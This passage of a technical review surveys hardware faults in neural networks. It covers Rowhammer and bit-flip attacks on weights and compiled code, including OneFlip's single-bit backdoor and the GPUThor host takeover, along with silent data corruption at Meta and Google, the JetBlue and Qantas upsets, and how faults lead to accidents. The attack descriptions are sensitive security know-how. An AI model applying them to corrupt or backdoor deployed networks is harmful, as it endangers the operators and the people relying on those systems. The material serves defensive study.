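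Bit flips also severely impaired language models. Two targeted sign flips reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, from 78 per cent to zero on 50 mathematics questions, whereas 27 random sign flips left it at 70 per cent. Flips in the top exponent bit required much less careful targeting, and a single random one reduced accuracy to 6 per cent.

Galil and colleagues made all these flips in software and assume an attacker who can already write to the stored weights. They list several ways to get that access, including malware with full control of the operating system. But such malware could replace the whole model, so using only a few flips would help mainly to avoid detection. Keeping the number of flips small matters much more with Rowhammer, because each flip is hard to obtain.

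A flip can also leave the network's ordinary accuracy almost intact. In a backdoor attack, the network works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a pattern in one corner of an image, and then gives the label the attacker wants. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, present OneFlip, a method that creates a backdoor by flipping one bit in a network that stores full-precision weights. In tests on traffic signs and several sets of photographs, an average of 99.6 per cent of images with the trigger received the attacker's label, and ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.06 per cent. These percentages apply once the right bit has been flipped and don't measure how likely an attacker is to flip it. Routine accuracy tests would probably miss the damage.

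Chen and colleagues attacked the program code instead of the weights. A compiler can turn a network into a stand-alone program whose machine instructions determine which layer reads which data and how often each loop runs. They compiled 16 such programs and flipped the bits of their code one at a time in software. Flipping any one of about 2 per cent of the bits could reduce an image classifier to guessing or badly distort an image generator's output. Quantized networks had a lower percentage of dangerous bits, but their code was longer, so each still had more than 10,000 of them.

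The flips broke the programs in several ways. In one case, a single flipped bit made an instruction compare the wrong number, so every parallel thread skipped its share of the calculation. In others, the program read from or wrote to the wrong place in memory, much like the address errors that Chai and colleagues traced in language models.

Many dangerous bits were in the same positions in programs with the same structure but different weights. An attacker who knew only the structure, which is often public, could therefore use substitute networks to predict the victim's dangerous bits with about 70 per cent accuracy.

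Chen and colleagues also ran the attack on a real computer with an Intel processor and one 8-gigabyte module of DDR4, the generation after DDR3. The attacking program had no special privileges. In 45 runs on nine compiled networks, the attack needed 1.4 flips on average and never crashed the victim. It reduced a DenseNet classifier's accuracy from 80 per cent to 11.4 per cent, about the same as guessing among ten labels. Preparation took about 41 hours per program, but the results could be reused against any network with the same structure.

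### CoarseHammer and the weak point of quantized networks

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) found that bit flips in quantized networks do most of their damage when they hit the few values kept at higher precision. In the convolutional networks tested, the vulnerable values are the 32-bit biases. In the language models, they are mainly the weights of the normalization layers, which the software keeps in floating point.

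The researchers first flipped single random bits in software. In ResNet-18, a flip in the high-precision values lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while a flip in the 8-bit weights had a median effect of zero. This is partly because a flip can change a 32-bit integer far more than an 8-bit one. An error in a bias also spreads widely, because the network adds the bias to every position in a channel for every input. A typical flip in ResNet-18's high-precision values changed 54 per cent of all activations by more than a tenth, compared with 1 per cent for a flip in the 8-bit weights.

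Their attack, CoarseHammer, takes advantage of this by accepting a flip in any bit of the high-precision values. Flipping a given bit of a bias changes it by the same amount whatever its value, so the attacker does not need to know the weights or have any test data. The attacker does need to know the network's architecture (its layers and the sizes of its arrays). The researchers assume the attacker has already worked this out, which earlier studies have shown to be possible in some settings.

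#### Results with ideal placement

In the first set of tests, software flipped randomly chosen bits among the high-precision values until accuracy fell to the level of guessing or the run reached its limit. These tests assume that every attempted flip succeeds. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing in at least 89.8 per cent of runs for the six convolutional networks, with a limit of 32 flips, and in at least 81.5 per cent for the four language models, with a limit of 64. For every network, the median run that reached this level needed 24 flips or fewer.

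Storing the weights in 4 or 6 bits did not prevent the attack, which still succeeded in at least 94.6 per cent of runs because the biases and normalization weights kept their precision. Retraining helped only partly. When the researchers continued to train the convolutional networks for 50 rounds while flipping up to four bits per round, four of the six networks fell to the accuracy of random guessing in every run. ResNet-50 recovered some accuracy between flips but still ended at an average of 24.6 per cent, down from 96.1.

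#### Simulated memory

The researchers next used simulated memory chips to examine the chance that weak cells lie in useful places. Suppose the attacker has tested m pages of memory, each cell is weak with probability p, and all the target values fit on one page. The chance of finding a page with a weak cell under one exact bit is about

m × p

If any of L bits will do, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)^(m × L)

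One gibibyte of memory contains 262,144 pages of 4 kibibytes. If one cell in 100 million is weak, the chance of finding a page with a weak cell at one exact bit position is about 0.26 per cent. If the attack can use any of the 1,120 bits in a page's 35 32-bit biases, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. An attack that needs 28 exact bits has practically no chance of succeeding.

The comparison with 28 exact bits is unfair to DeepHammer, which searches only among bits that the memory can flip. The researchers therefore ran the competing attacks on the same simulated chips. With one weak cell in 100 million, DeepHammer flipped more bits than CoarseHammer but never reduced a network to guessing, because its flips hit 8-bit weights. CoarseHammer did so in up to 84 per cent of runs, depending on the network. When success required only a loss of one tenth of the accuracy, DeepHammer did better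 in 4 of 24 comparisons.

#### Results on a real server

Finally, Abumandour and colleagues carried out the whole attack on an Intel server with two 8-gigabyte DDR4 modules. The attacking program had no special privileges and no access to the model file, but it shared a processor with the victim and could influence which pages of memory the operating system gave it. The table shows the results when the attacker used 32 prepared pages:

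| Network | Normal accuracy | Median accuracy after the attack | Guessing level | Average flips that hit a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 78.0% | 11.1% | 11.2% | 3.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 95.9% | 10.1% | 11.2% | 13.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.1% | 13.4% | 11.2% | 10.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.2% | 11.5% | 11.2% | 2.5 |
| MobileNetV1 | 85.4% | 50.2% | 50.0% | 5.3 |
| DS-CNN (speech commands) | 92.0% | 9.0% | 9.6% | 2.4 |
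| Four language models | 56.5–63.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 125–130 |

Once the memory was ready, the attack took 24 to 32 seconds, and fewer than 3 per cent of attempts crashed the victim. Because the accuracies are medians, up to half of the attempts on each network may have done less damage than the reported figures suggest. The language models received about twice as many flips as the ideal-placement tests allowed, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

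The memory in this server was unusually easy to attack by the standard of the simulations, because about 37 cells in every million were weak, several thousand times the lowest rate simulated. (The module that Chen and colleagues used had about 8 per million.) The real attack therefore confirms that an attacker can succeed without the weights, but only the simulation supports the claim that the attack would work on memory with very few weak cells.

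Abumandour and colleagues also tried the attack in software against two published defences, and neither prevented it.

### Graphics memory and the limits of error correction

The attacks on real machines described so far targeted main memory, but many networks run on graphics processors, which have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits with Rowhammer on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000. They found eight flips in four of the card's roughly 200 to 400 memory banks.

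They used four of these flips to attack five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the flips landed on the top exponent bit, and either one could reduce a network's accuracy almost to zero. ResNet-50, for example, fell from 80.26 per cent to 0.08 per cent. The other two landed in the mantissa and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. None of the flips could reach the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so they did little damage to networks in that format.

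Each published accuracy is the worst result of 50 attempts. The researchers shifted the victim's data between attempts so that the flip struck a different weight each time. After eight attempts, the average loss of accuracy was already more than 99 per cent. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that flipping the top exponent bit is dangerous for a large share of weights.

For the attack to work, the attacker must be able to run programs on the same card as the victim, which some cloud services allow by giving users alternating time slices. The memory software must also reuse freed space predictably, and error correction must be off. The researchers found no flips on an A100, a data-centre processor with a different type of memory, or on an RTX 3080 laptop card, but they caution that a stronger attack might succeed on these.

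In response, Nvidia urged customers in July 2025 to turn on system-level ECC. The company said the risk varied with the memory chip, the platform and its settings (The Hacker News, 2025). TechSpot reported in *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* that the advice also covered Jetson computers and that nobody was known to be exploiting the weakness. ECC corrected the single flips that GPUHammer could produce, but on the A6000 it used about 6.5 per cent of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent.

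In April 2026, researchers disclosed three more attacks on Nvidia cards: GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach. They corrupted the tables that record which memory each program may use, rather than a network's weights, and so gave the attacker control of the host computer. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), GDDRHammer and GeForge worked only when the IOMMU was switched off, as it was by default. This hardware unit limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. GPUBreach worked even with it on. An attacker with this much control could overwrite any weight directly, so the write access that Galil and colleagues assume is more plausible on a shared machine.

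All four attacks still produced few flips by the standards of main memory. That changed in August 2026, when Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, published an attack that concentrated its memory accesses on the rows next to the victim's data. Earlier attacks had spent much of their effort on decoy rows, which distract the memory's built-in protection. The table compares the number of flips on the RTX A6000:

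| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | What the researchers did with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Damaged image classifiers |
| GeForge | 18 | Took over the host computer, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Took over the host computer, with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Took over the host computer, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Crashed the card and took over the host computer, with ECC on |

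With so many flips, some fall close enough together to defeat ECC, which on these cards is thought to protect data in 16-byte groups. In tests with ECC off on four card models, the researchers found 387 groups with two flips and two groups with three. Three flips can cause ECC to "correct" the wrong bit, so the card continues with bad data and reports no error.

They then turned ECC on and attacked the A6000 again. The card had about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each error stopped the card until someone reset it. The attackers also gained control of the host, partly because the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error, and programs could use the corrupted data during that time.

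The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that the takeover worked on all four models with ECC enabled. The paper supports this only for the A6000. The other three were rented cloud cards, and the provider offered no way to turn ECC on.

ECC still gives a network's weights some protection. Detectable double flips outnumbered triple flips by almost 200 to 1, so an attacker trying to alter a weight silently would probably crash the card many times first. A network that needs 25 milliseconds per frame would also make at most one or two predictions with corrupted data before the card stopped. But ECC does not protect the weights if the attacker takes over the host, because the attacker can then change them through normal writes, which ECC treats as valid.

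In August 2026, Nvidia updated its advice to recommend combining ECC with an active IOMMU, according to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers. Nvidia does not consider ECC alone a complete solution. A driver update cannot fully fix the problem because the weakness is in the memory chips. Nvidia also advises operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, which are the most likely signs of an attack that ECC has partly blocked.

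### How far the results apply to industrial controllers

All these Rowhammer results come from servers or graphics cards on which the attacker could run a program. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes cloud operators as most at risk and home and office users as less exposed. An industrial controller is closer to the second group. It normally runs a fixed set of programs for one owner, so an attacker would have to break in before attempting Rowhammer. If the controller's software runs with full privileges, the intruder could replace the weights without using Rowhammer.

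Rowhammer would help an intruder more on a computer that runs several suppliers' software and relies on the operating system to keep the programs apart. For example, a factory might use one workstation for both camera inspection and other suppliers' programs. If that workstation has an RTX A4000 or A6000 GPU, the published results apply almost directly.

Whether Rowhammer threatens smaller devices depends largely on their type of memory. Microcontrollers generally keep weights in flash memory or on-chip SRAM, which Rowhammer does not affect. Abumandour and colleagues say that their attack does not cover accelerators that hold the vulnerable values in SRAM. Larger boards such as the Jetson use DRAM, which Rowhammer can affect, and researchers have flipped bits in similar memory in mobile phones. An attack on a network running on such a board is therefore plausible, but no one appears to have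 published a demonstration.

A test that found no bit flips would not prove that a GPU is safe from them, because attacks improve. GPUThor caused about 7,000 times as many flips as GPUHammer on the same model of card, the A6000.

Physical attacks are the better-documented threat to embedded hardware. Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier studies of microcontrollers, reconfigurable chips and a USB accelerator, all of which used lasers, electromagnetic pulses, or clock or voltage glitches. On an ARM Cortex-M4, a 32-bit microcontroller common in industry, one pulse could end a convolution early and cause a wrong prediction. A clock glitch on the same type of chip made the network assign every input to the first label. On a reconfigurable chip, pulses corrupted stored weights and lowered accuracy by up to 40 per cent. Physical attacks also caused the collapses that Kučerák and colleagues reported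 on the Neural Compute Stick 2.

Most of these attacks caused errors without controlling which wrong answer the network gave. Hommes and colleagues achieved more control on a Cortex-M4 with pulses and voltage glitches. They first planted a backdoor in the network, then used a fault during inference to produce the exact internal pattern that triggered it, so the camera image contains no trigger. They tested the method only on handwritten digits and small photographs. The attacker has to tamper with the model before installation and later stand next to the device with the right equipment.

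Attacks that need physical access are hard to carry out in a guarded plant, but easier on a delivery robot, a parked car or a roadside cabinet. An attacker can also buy an identical device and practise on it.

The findings about which values are dangerous apply more widely than the attacks because they depend on the network's number format, not on how a bit flips. Small devices commonly use the combination of 8-bit weights and 32-bit biases that CoarseHammer exploits. Three of the networks in that study have between 22,600 and 211,000 parameters and could fit on a microcontroller.

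Small networks may even be more exposed to accidental faults. In most of the convolutional networks that Abumandour and colleagues tested, biases make up such a tiny share of the stored bits that random flips seldom hit them. In DS-CNN, the smallest network, high-precision values account for 9.7 per cent of the bits. Up to 32 random flips per run, anywhere in its parameters, reduced its accuracy to chance in a third of the runs.

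## What has been seen in service

Meta uses its own accelerators to run the neural networks that choose which posts and advertisements people see. When its engineers designed the second generation, MTIA 2i, they did not know how often its memory would fail, so they put off deciding whether to protect it. They later decided using data from working servers, as Coburn, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip*.

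### Memory errors in Meta's inference chips

The MTIA 2i accelerator keeps most of a network in LPDDR, a low-power memory with no built-in error-correcting code (ECC). The accelerator's memory controller therefore has to handle error correction, which is inefficient. The alternative was to leave ECC off and deal with occasional errors in some other way, which seemed possible because a recommendation is only a statistical guess.

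The engineers began by counting errors as they installed the chips. Of the first 1,700 servers, 24 per cent had memory errors, typically on one accelerator card per server. Each server holds 24 chips, so if each affected server had one faulty chip, about 1 chip in 100 had errors. The engineers judged the error rate too high, and they had no efficient way to detect the errors reliably without ECC.

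Coburn and colleagues don't give the period over which the errors occurred, so the figure can't be converted into FIT. They also don't give the cause, and the concentration of errors on single cards doesn't reveal it. If errors occurred at random and 24 per cent of servers had at least one, about 87 per cent of those servers would have exactly one, so particle strikes and weak memory cells would produce much the same pattern.

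Next, the engineers injected errors to find out which data were most sensitive to them. About 90 per cent of a recommendation model consists of tables that hold a row of numbers for each item, such as a post, and the model looks up rows by their index. Bit flips in the indices, in the table rows or in certain bits of the floating-point weights could corrupt the output or turn it into "not a number", in some cases with high probability. A flipped bit in an index makes the chip fetch the wrong row. The dangerous weight bits were presumably the high exponent bits, since most of Meta's recommendation models use 16-bit floating point.

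Based on these results, the engineers considered protecting only the sensitive regions of memory, but found it hard to balance speed against protection. One likely reason is that the tables are sensitive and make up most of the model. The engineers also tried checking the data in software with hashes, short fingerprints that change when the data changes, but this took too much computing time.

The last option was to rely on Meta's products to tolerate the errors. The product teams could already detect anomalies, such as a fall in advertising revenue caused by bad rankings. But they concluded that so many memory errors would overwhelm the people who handle those alerts, with a high risk of losing revenue or users' attention. Meta turned ECC on, which reduced throughput by 10 to 15 per cent. Even so, the chips cost on average 44 per cent less to own and run than graphics processors.

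Ruospo and colleagues found that some designers of embedded devices reason that they can leave out ECC because neural networks are resilient. The case is strong evidence against that reasoning. It is weaker evidence about wrong answers, because Coburn and colleagues do not report how many recommendations the errors changed.

The 24 per cent also applies to far more memory than a vehicle or robot carries. Each MTIA 2i chip has 64 to 128 gigabytes. If errors scale with capacity, a controller with 4 gigabytes of similar memory would have about a thirty-second to a sixteenth of the chip's rate, or errors in roughly 300 to 600 of every million controllers over the same unknown period. A controller working alone would also lack a signal such as advertising revenue to show that something is wrong.

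### Silent errors across whole fleets

ECC in memory does not catch faulty arithmetic, a problem Meta had already encountered in ordinary processors. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes silent errors that caused rows to go missing from a database. A simple calculation had wrongly returned 0, according to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*. Google's engineers found similar "mercurial cores", processor cores with manufacturing defects that make them occasionally miscalculate. Pan's *When the Hardware Lies* (2026) reports second-hand that the damage at Google included corrupted encryption keys and deleted live data.

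Meta (2025) estimates that silent corruption now affects about one device in a thousand, whereas soft errors had previously fallen to one fault per million devices. The company links the increase to denser circuits in accelerators. Mitra and colleagues likewise estimate that about one in a thousand chips in Google's data centres has a defect that causes silent corruption.

The thousandfold difference is less reliable, because Meta gives no period for either number. A defective chip is counted once, but soft errors keep occurring, so their total depends on how long they are counted. By Li and colleagues' estimate, a million cars, each with one unprotected buffer, would together have about three flipped bits a day. Meta's figure of one per million probably covers only the soft errors that remained after ECC and other protections.

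A defect stays in the same chip and causes an error whenever the conditions that trigger it are present. Those conditions include the numbers in the calculation, the voltage, the clock frequency, the temperature and the age of the device. A particle strike, by contrast, hits a chip at random and is unlikely to hit the same circuit again.

Testing cannot rule out these errors because they depend on the data. Two 32-bit numbers can form 2⁶⁴ pairs, and trying all of them on one multiplier at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A neural network uses the same weights in every inference, so a multiplier that fails on a particular weight might fail on many images in a row. A different network on the same chip might never trigger the defect.

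As a rough estimate for vehicles, suppose one in a thousand chips in a million cars is defective, and each of those produces wrong results at the median rate that Mitra and colleagues measured, 820,000 per billion hours. If all the cars ran continuously, the same 1,000 cars would produce about 20 wrong results a day, compared with the three bit flips a day from soft errors, most of which are harmless. The data-centre rates may overstate the problem for cars, but the comparison suggests that particle strikes may not be the main source of silent errors.

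Changes in such a small defect rate are hard to detect with ordinary acceptance tests. Meta tested about 3,000 MTIA 2i chips at three clock speeds, with ten tests per chip, before raising the speed from the planned 1.1 gigahertz to 1.35. Coburn and colleagues saw a negligible drop in the pass rate. But at one defect per thousand, the sample would have contained only about three defective chips, so even if the higher speed had doubled that number, the pass rate would barely have changed. Meta also monitors the chips after installation, which gives it a better chance of finding such defects.

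Large training runs provide a few more figures, because thousands of processors work on one calculation and engineers watch its progress closely. According to Lockwood's *Silent data corruption*, Google reported silent corruption "every week or two", and Meta found six cases in 54 days on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 processors. Meta's count works out at about 290 FIT per processor, which is a minimum because it includes only the errors that somebody noticed. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) describe *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* as the first study of how real silent corruption affects the training of language models.

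| Hardware | What the figure counts | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 2i inference servers | Servers with memory errors | 24% of 1,700 | Not stated |
| Devices in Meta's data centres | Silent corruption faults | About 1 per 1,000 devices | Not stated |
| Chips in Google's data centres | Defective chips that had passed factory tests | About 1 per 1,000 chips | Not a rate over time |
| About 16,000 H100 processors in training | Silent corruptions that Meta noticed | 6 | 54 days |

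Only the H100 figure can be converted directly into a failure rate, and it comes from training, not inference.

### The JetBlue upset of October 2025

In aviation, there is a better chance than in most industries of tracing an injury to a wrong value in a computer, because airliners carry flight recorders and official investigators examine their accidents in detail. The two best-known cases involved conventional flight-control software, not neural networks.

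On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 with 124 people on board, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when it suddenly pitched nose-down and lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These facts come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) preliminary report, as reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025).

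The flight recorder showed that the elevator, the part of the tail that pitches the aircraft, had moved in step with the forces on the passengers. Wise (2026) explains in *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* that this meant something had commanded the dive. The autopilot was on throughout, so suspicion fell on the two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch and roll. JetBlue blamed the second ELAC in its fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

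#### What Airbus concluded

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that its analysis of the event showed that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. It alerted airlines to a weakness in ELACs running software version L104. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and most soon returned to service with the previous version, L103+.

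Airbus reached this explanation by elimination. *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, describes how Airbus engineers tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a bit flip caused by radiation. According to Wise, examination of the ELACs had found no physical damage and no software fault that could explain the dive by itself.

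That is reasonable evidence, but an argument by elimination depends on having considered every alternative. The flipped bit can't be recovered, because a soft error leaves no mark on the hardware. Returning to the older L103+ software doesn't test the explanation either, since that would also have removed the problem if L104 had an ordinary bug unrelated to radiation.

The reference to the Sun is the weakest part, because SIDC notes that no solar proton event was in progress on 30 October. SIDC considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more plausible. If that is right, the danger did not depend on a solar storm, since cosmic rays arrive all the time.

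A strong solar storm occurred on 11 November, after the incident. Radiation at cruising altitude rose to nearly ten times its normal level, and experts estimated that aircraft memory could have had about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak. At that rate, about six bits would flip per hour in 100 megabytes of unprotected network weights.

In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, safety engineer Daniels (2026) suggests how a software update could make an aircraft vulnerable to a hardware fault. Daniels suspects that the L104 update added a function that the other computers did not cross-check, and that the software lacked safeguards such as spare copies of critical data. Daniels calls this a guess because Airbus has not published the details.

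#### The computer switchover

BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation bureau, adds that the dive "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover", when control passes from one computer to the other. The notice repeats preliminary information from the American authorities and is not a separate French finding. AeroInside quotes the NTSB using almost the same words on 7 November.

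The switchover may have ended the dive or caused it. In Wise's account, a bit flip made one ELAC command the dive, and the other then detected the problem and took over. Alternatively, the switchover might have produced the false command, through a timing problem or a mismatch between the two computers.

AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, the maker of the ELACs. They allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring ELAC fault that caused uncommanded changes in pitch. Records of earlier events, if they emerged, would make a chance particle strike a less convincing explanation, but a lawsuit is not itself evidence of a fault.

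#### What the NTSB has established

The NTSB has established what happened to the aircraft, but it has not announced a cause. Its preliminary report, released in January 2026, notes that Airbus had identified the design of the ELAC software as a "possible contributing factor". The report's account of the event does not mention radiation. Investigators sent other components to their manufacturers for testing.

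The European regulator, EASA, still bars L104 from the affected aircraft under *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July to replace the emergency order. The directive describes an ELAC malfunction as a possible contributing factor and also does not mention radiation. The NTSB had not published a final report when Wise's article appeared in August 2026. The manufacturer's explanation, a particle strike, is therefore plausible but not officially confirmed.

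### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72 pitched down twice while cruising at 37,000 feet, injuring at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains how wrong data passed through the aircraft's protections.

The A330 has three units that measure its motion and the air around it. One unit began sending brief false values, or spikes, and marked some as valid. The spikes included readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing loses lift when this angle is too steep, so the flight-control computers push the nose down when the reading is high.

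The computers compared the angle readings from all three units and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those differed sharply from the other two readings, the computers ignored new data and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through as the computers returned to live data. This happened on flight 72, and the computers commanded a dive. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling.

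Many of the spikes arose because the unit's processor attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. An altitude labelled as an angle, for example, would be a perfectly good number in the wrong place. The ATSB could not determine what triggered the mix-up. It considered software bugs, hardware faults, temperature and electromagnetic interference, and found each unlikely. For a particle strike, it had too little evidence to decide either way. (SIDC's article states that the ATSB considered a particle strike extremely unlikely, which does not match the bureau's own report.)

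The same unit had failed in the same way two years earlier, and another unit did so two months after the accident. These two failures and the accident were the only known cases in 128 million hours of operation, a rate of about 23 FIT. Two failures in one unit would be a remarkable coincidence if particles struck at random and all units were equally sensitive. The ATSB explains them as a rare trigger acting on hardware that was already slightly susceptible. Particle strikes and weak circuits may therefore combine to cause a failure, which makes it hard to attribute field failures to one or the other.

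Once the spikes began, they continued until someone switched the unit off. After a restart the unit worked normally, as a network with corrupted weights does after its weights are reloaded.

### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

Meta's publications describe hardware faults in machines that run neural networks, but no resulting accident. The two aircraft upsets injured people but involved no neural network. The attacks described in the previous section were demonstrations by researchers.

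None of these sources documents an accident or a hostile attack traced to a hardware fault in a deployed network. This is only weak evidence that such events are rare, because investigators would find one very hard to recognize.

Physical evidence of a fault rarely lasts beyond the next camera image or, if the fault corrupted a weight, the next restart. JetBlue's mechanics replaced the suspect ELAC, tested the system and found no further faults. Australian investigators had full flight data from Qantas 72 and three years to study it, but could not identify the trigger. A delivery robot that hits a cyclist is unlikely to have recorded the values inside its network at that moment.

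A wrong prediction caused by a fault also looks like an ordinary mistake. If a car's healthy network makes a serious mistake in one frame out of 10,000, it makes about 14 an hour at 40 frames per second. The memory in the earlier FIT example would add one wrong output every 33 million hours, so nearly half a billion ordinary mistakes would occur for each one caused by that memory. An investigator who found a wrong label would have little reason to suspect the hardware. The same ratio means that random faults may cause very few accidents, which is also consistent with the lack of reports.

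How much the silence proves depends on the chance that an investigator would identify a fault if one had caused the accident. If that chance is q and there have been N such accidents, the probability that none of them appears in the records is

(1 − q)^N

If q is 1 per cent, there is about a 60 per cent chance that 50 accidents would leave no record, but if q is 50 per cent, the chance is only 3 per cent for just five accidents. Nobody has measured q for neural networks, but the two aircraft cases suggest that it is low even when the evidence is unusually good.

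Large computing companies find silent errors by looking for them. Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, runs shorter tests alongside normal work and analyses software crashes for signs of a bad processor core. Silent errors during inference are still difficult to find. Large deviations in the results can set off an alarm, but smaller ones need extensive debugging that can occupy hundreds of engineers. The owner of a few dozen robots has neither the staff for this nor enough identical machines for a faulty one to stand out.

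Some safety-critical equipment counts its own errors. Daniels helped write software for the Airbus A380's landing gear that kept three copies of critical data, repaired any copy that differed and recorded the number of corruptions in permanent memory. Daniels suspects that bit flips are common at cruising altitude, but gives no count from the aircraft in service. The counts a machine records may never reach the people who estimate risks.

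Stealthy attacks such as OneFlip may be even harder to find, because restarting the machine could erase the altered weight before anyone examines it.

Engineers can distinguish hardware faults from ordinary mistakes by repeating the calculation. According to Lockwood, Google made its training runs exactly repeatable and replayed them after a suspected error. A vehicle could save the camera image and the network's output, and engineers could later run the same image on a fault-free chip. If the network made the same mistake, the original hardware was probably not the cause. If it gave the right answer by a clear margin, they would have reason to examine the original chip. The vehicle would have to save the exact image, because a slightly different one might not reproduce an ordinary mistake.

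## From a wrong prediction to an accident

If a flipped bit in an activation makes a car's network label a truck as a bird, the wrong label lasts for one camera frame, or 25 milliseconds at 40 frames per second. A car at 100 km/h travels about 70 centimetres in that time. The error can cause a collision only if it gets past the software that combines data from different frames and sensors, changes what the car does, and happens when the car has little room to spare.

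### Between the network and the brakes

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes these obstacles in two commercial driving systems, Nvidia's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. The software keeps a "world model", a list of nearby objects with their estimated positions and speeds. If a truck has been on the list for two seconds and the network misses it in one frame, the tracking software keeps it on the list. The software also merges the camera's detections with those from a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, so a truck that the camera network misclassifies as a bird should still appear as a large object in the lidar data. A feedback controller then smooths the commands to the throttle, brakes and steering, which limits the effect of a single absurd command.

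These defences work much less well against persistent errors. A tracker eventually drops a truck that the network no longer detects, and a controller that keeps receiving the same wrong command will carry it out. The lidar is an independent check on the camera only if a single fault cannot corrupt both results. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) uses the term "fault-containment region" for subsystems that a single fault can affect together because they share a resource. If the camera and lidar networks run on the same graphics processor, they are in the same region, and a fault in the processor's scheduler could disturb both.

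When a wrong command does reach the wheels, the outcome depends on the car's remaining margin, which Jha and colleagues call the safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. In one simulated case, a car was driving at 33.5 metres per second (about 120 km/h) when another car moved into its lane and cut δ from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the first car could no longer stop in time. If δ had still been 20 metres, it would probably have recovered.

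### An inspection camera and a robot that must stop

Suppose a camera on a production line photographs five parts per second, a network accepts or rejects each one, and one part in 1,000 is defective. A fault that lasts one frame affects one part. That part is almost certainly good, so the usual harm is that a good part is rejected. The camera photographs each part only once, so no later frame can correct a mistake, but someone has plenty of time to find a bad part before anybody uses it.

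A corrupted weight is more serious. If it makes the network accept every part, about 18 defective parts an hour get through. A line that is working correctly rejects about nine parts every half hour, and the chance of it rejecting none in that time is e⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,000. An alarm that goes off after half an hour without a reject would therefore catch this failure after about nine defective parts, most of them probably still in the building. It would not catch a network that missed only one kind of crack. Whether a missed defect hurts anyone depends on what the part is for. A defective brake part may cause an accident months later, far from the factory.

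The robot has much less time. Suppose it moves at v = 1.5 metres per second, needs t = 0.1 seconds to react, and brakes at a = 1.5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

v × t + v²/(2a) = 0.15 + 0.75 = 0.9 metres

If a person is standing 2 metres ahead, the robot has 1.1 metres to spare. At 20 frames per second it moves 7.5 centimetres per frame, so its network can miss the person in 14 consecutive frames and the robot will still stop in time. If the person steps out from behind a shelf 1 metre ahead, the network can miss them in only one frame. If it misses them in two, the robot hits them at about 0.4 metres per second.

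The filter that protects against false alarms can make this worse. Some designers make a robot wait for a detection in three consecutive frames before it stops. If a fault prevents detection in the third frame, the count starts again and the robot travels another 22.5 centimetres. Stopping after a single detection avoids this delay, but the robot then stops for every false detection.

No filter can help if a corrupted weight stops the network from detecting people. Factories therefore commonly add a laser scanner with its own controller, which stops the robot when anything enters a set zone. A fault in the network then mainly causes lost production time. If there is no scanner, the network itself is the safety function and must meet the failure limits for safety functions.

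### Random and chosen faults in simulated driving

Researchers test the whole chain by connecting the driving software to a simulator, so that each wrong command changes the next camera images. This is called closed-loop testing. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019), an early tool, measured traffic violations per kilometre and the time from a fault to a violation, instead of counting changed labels. In preliminary tests, delaying a driving network's commands by up to 30 frames, or 2 seconds, greatly increased the number of violations. This is to be expected, because a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in 2 seconds.

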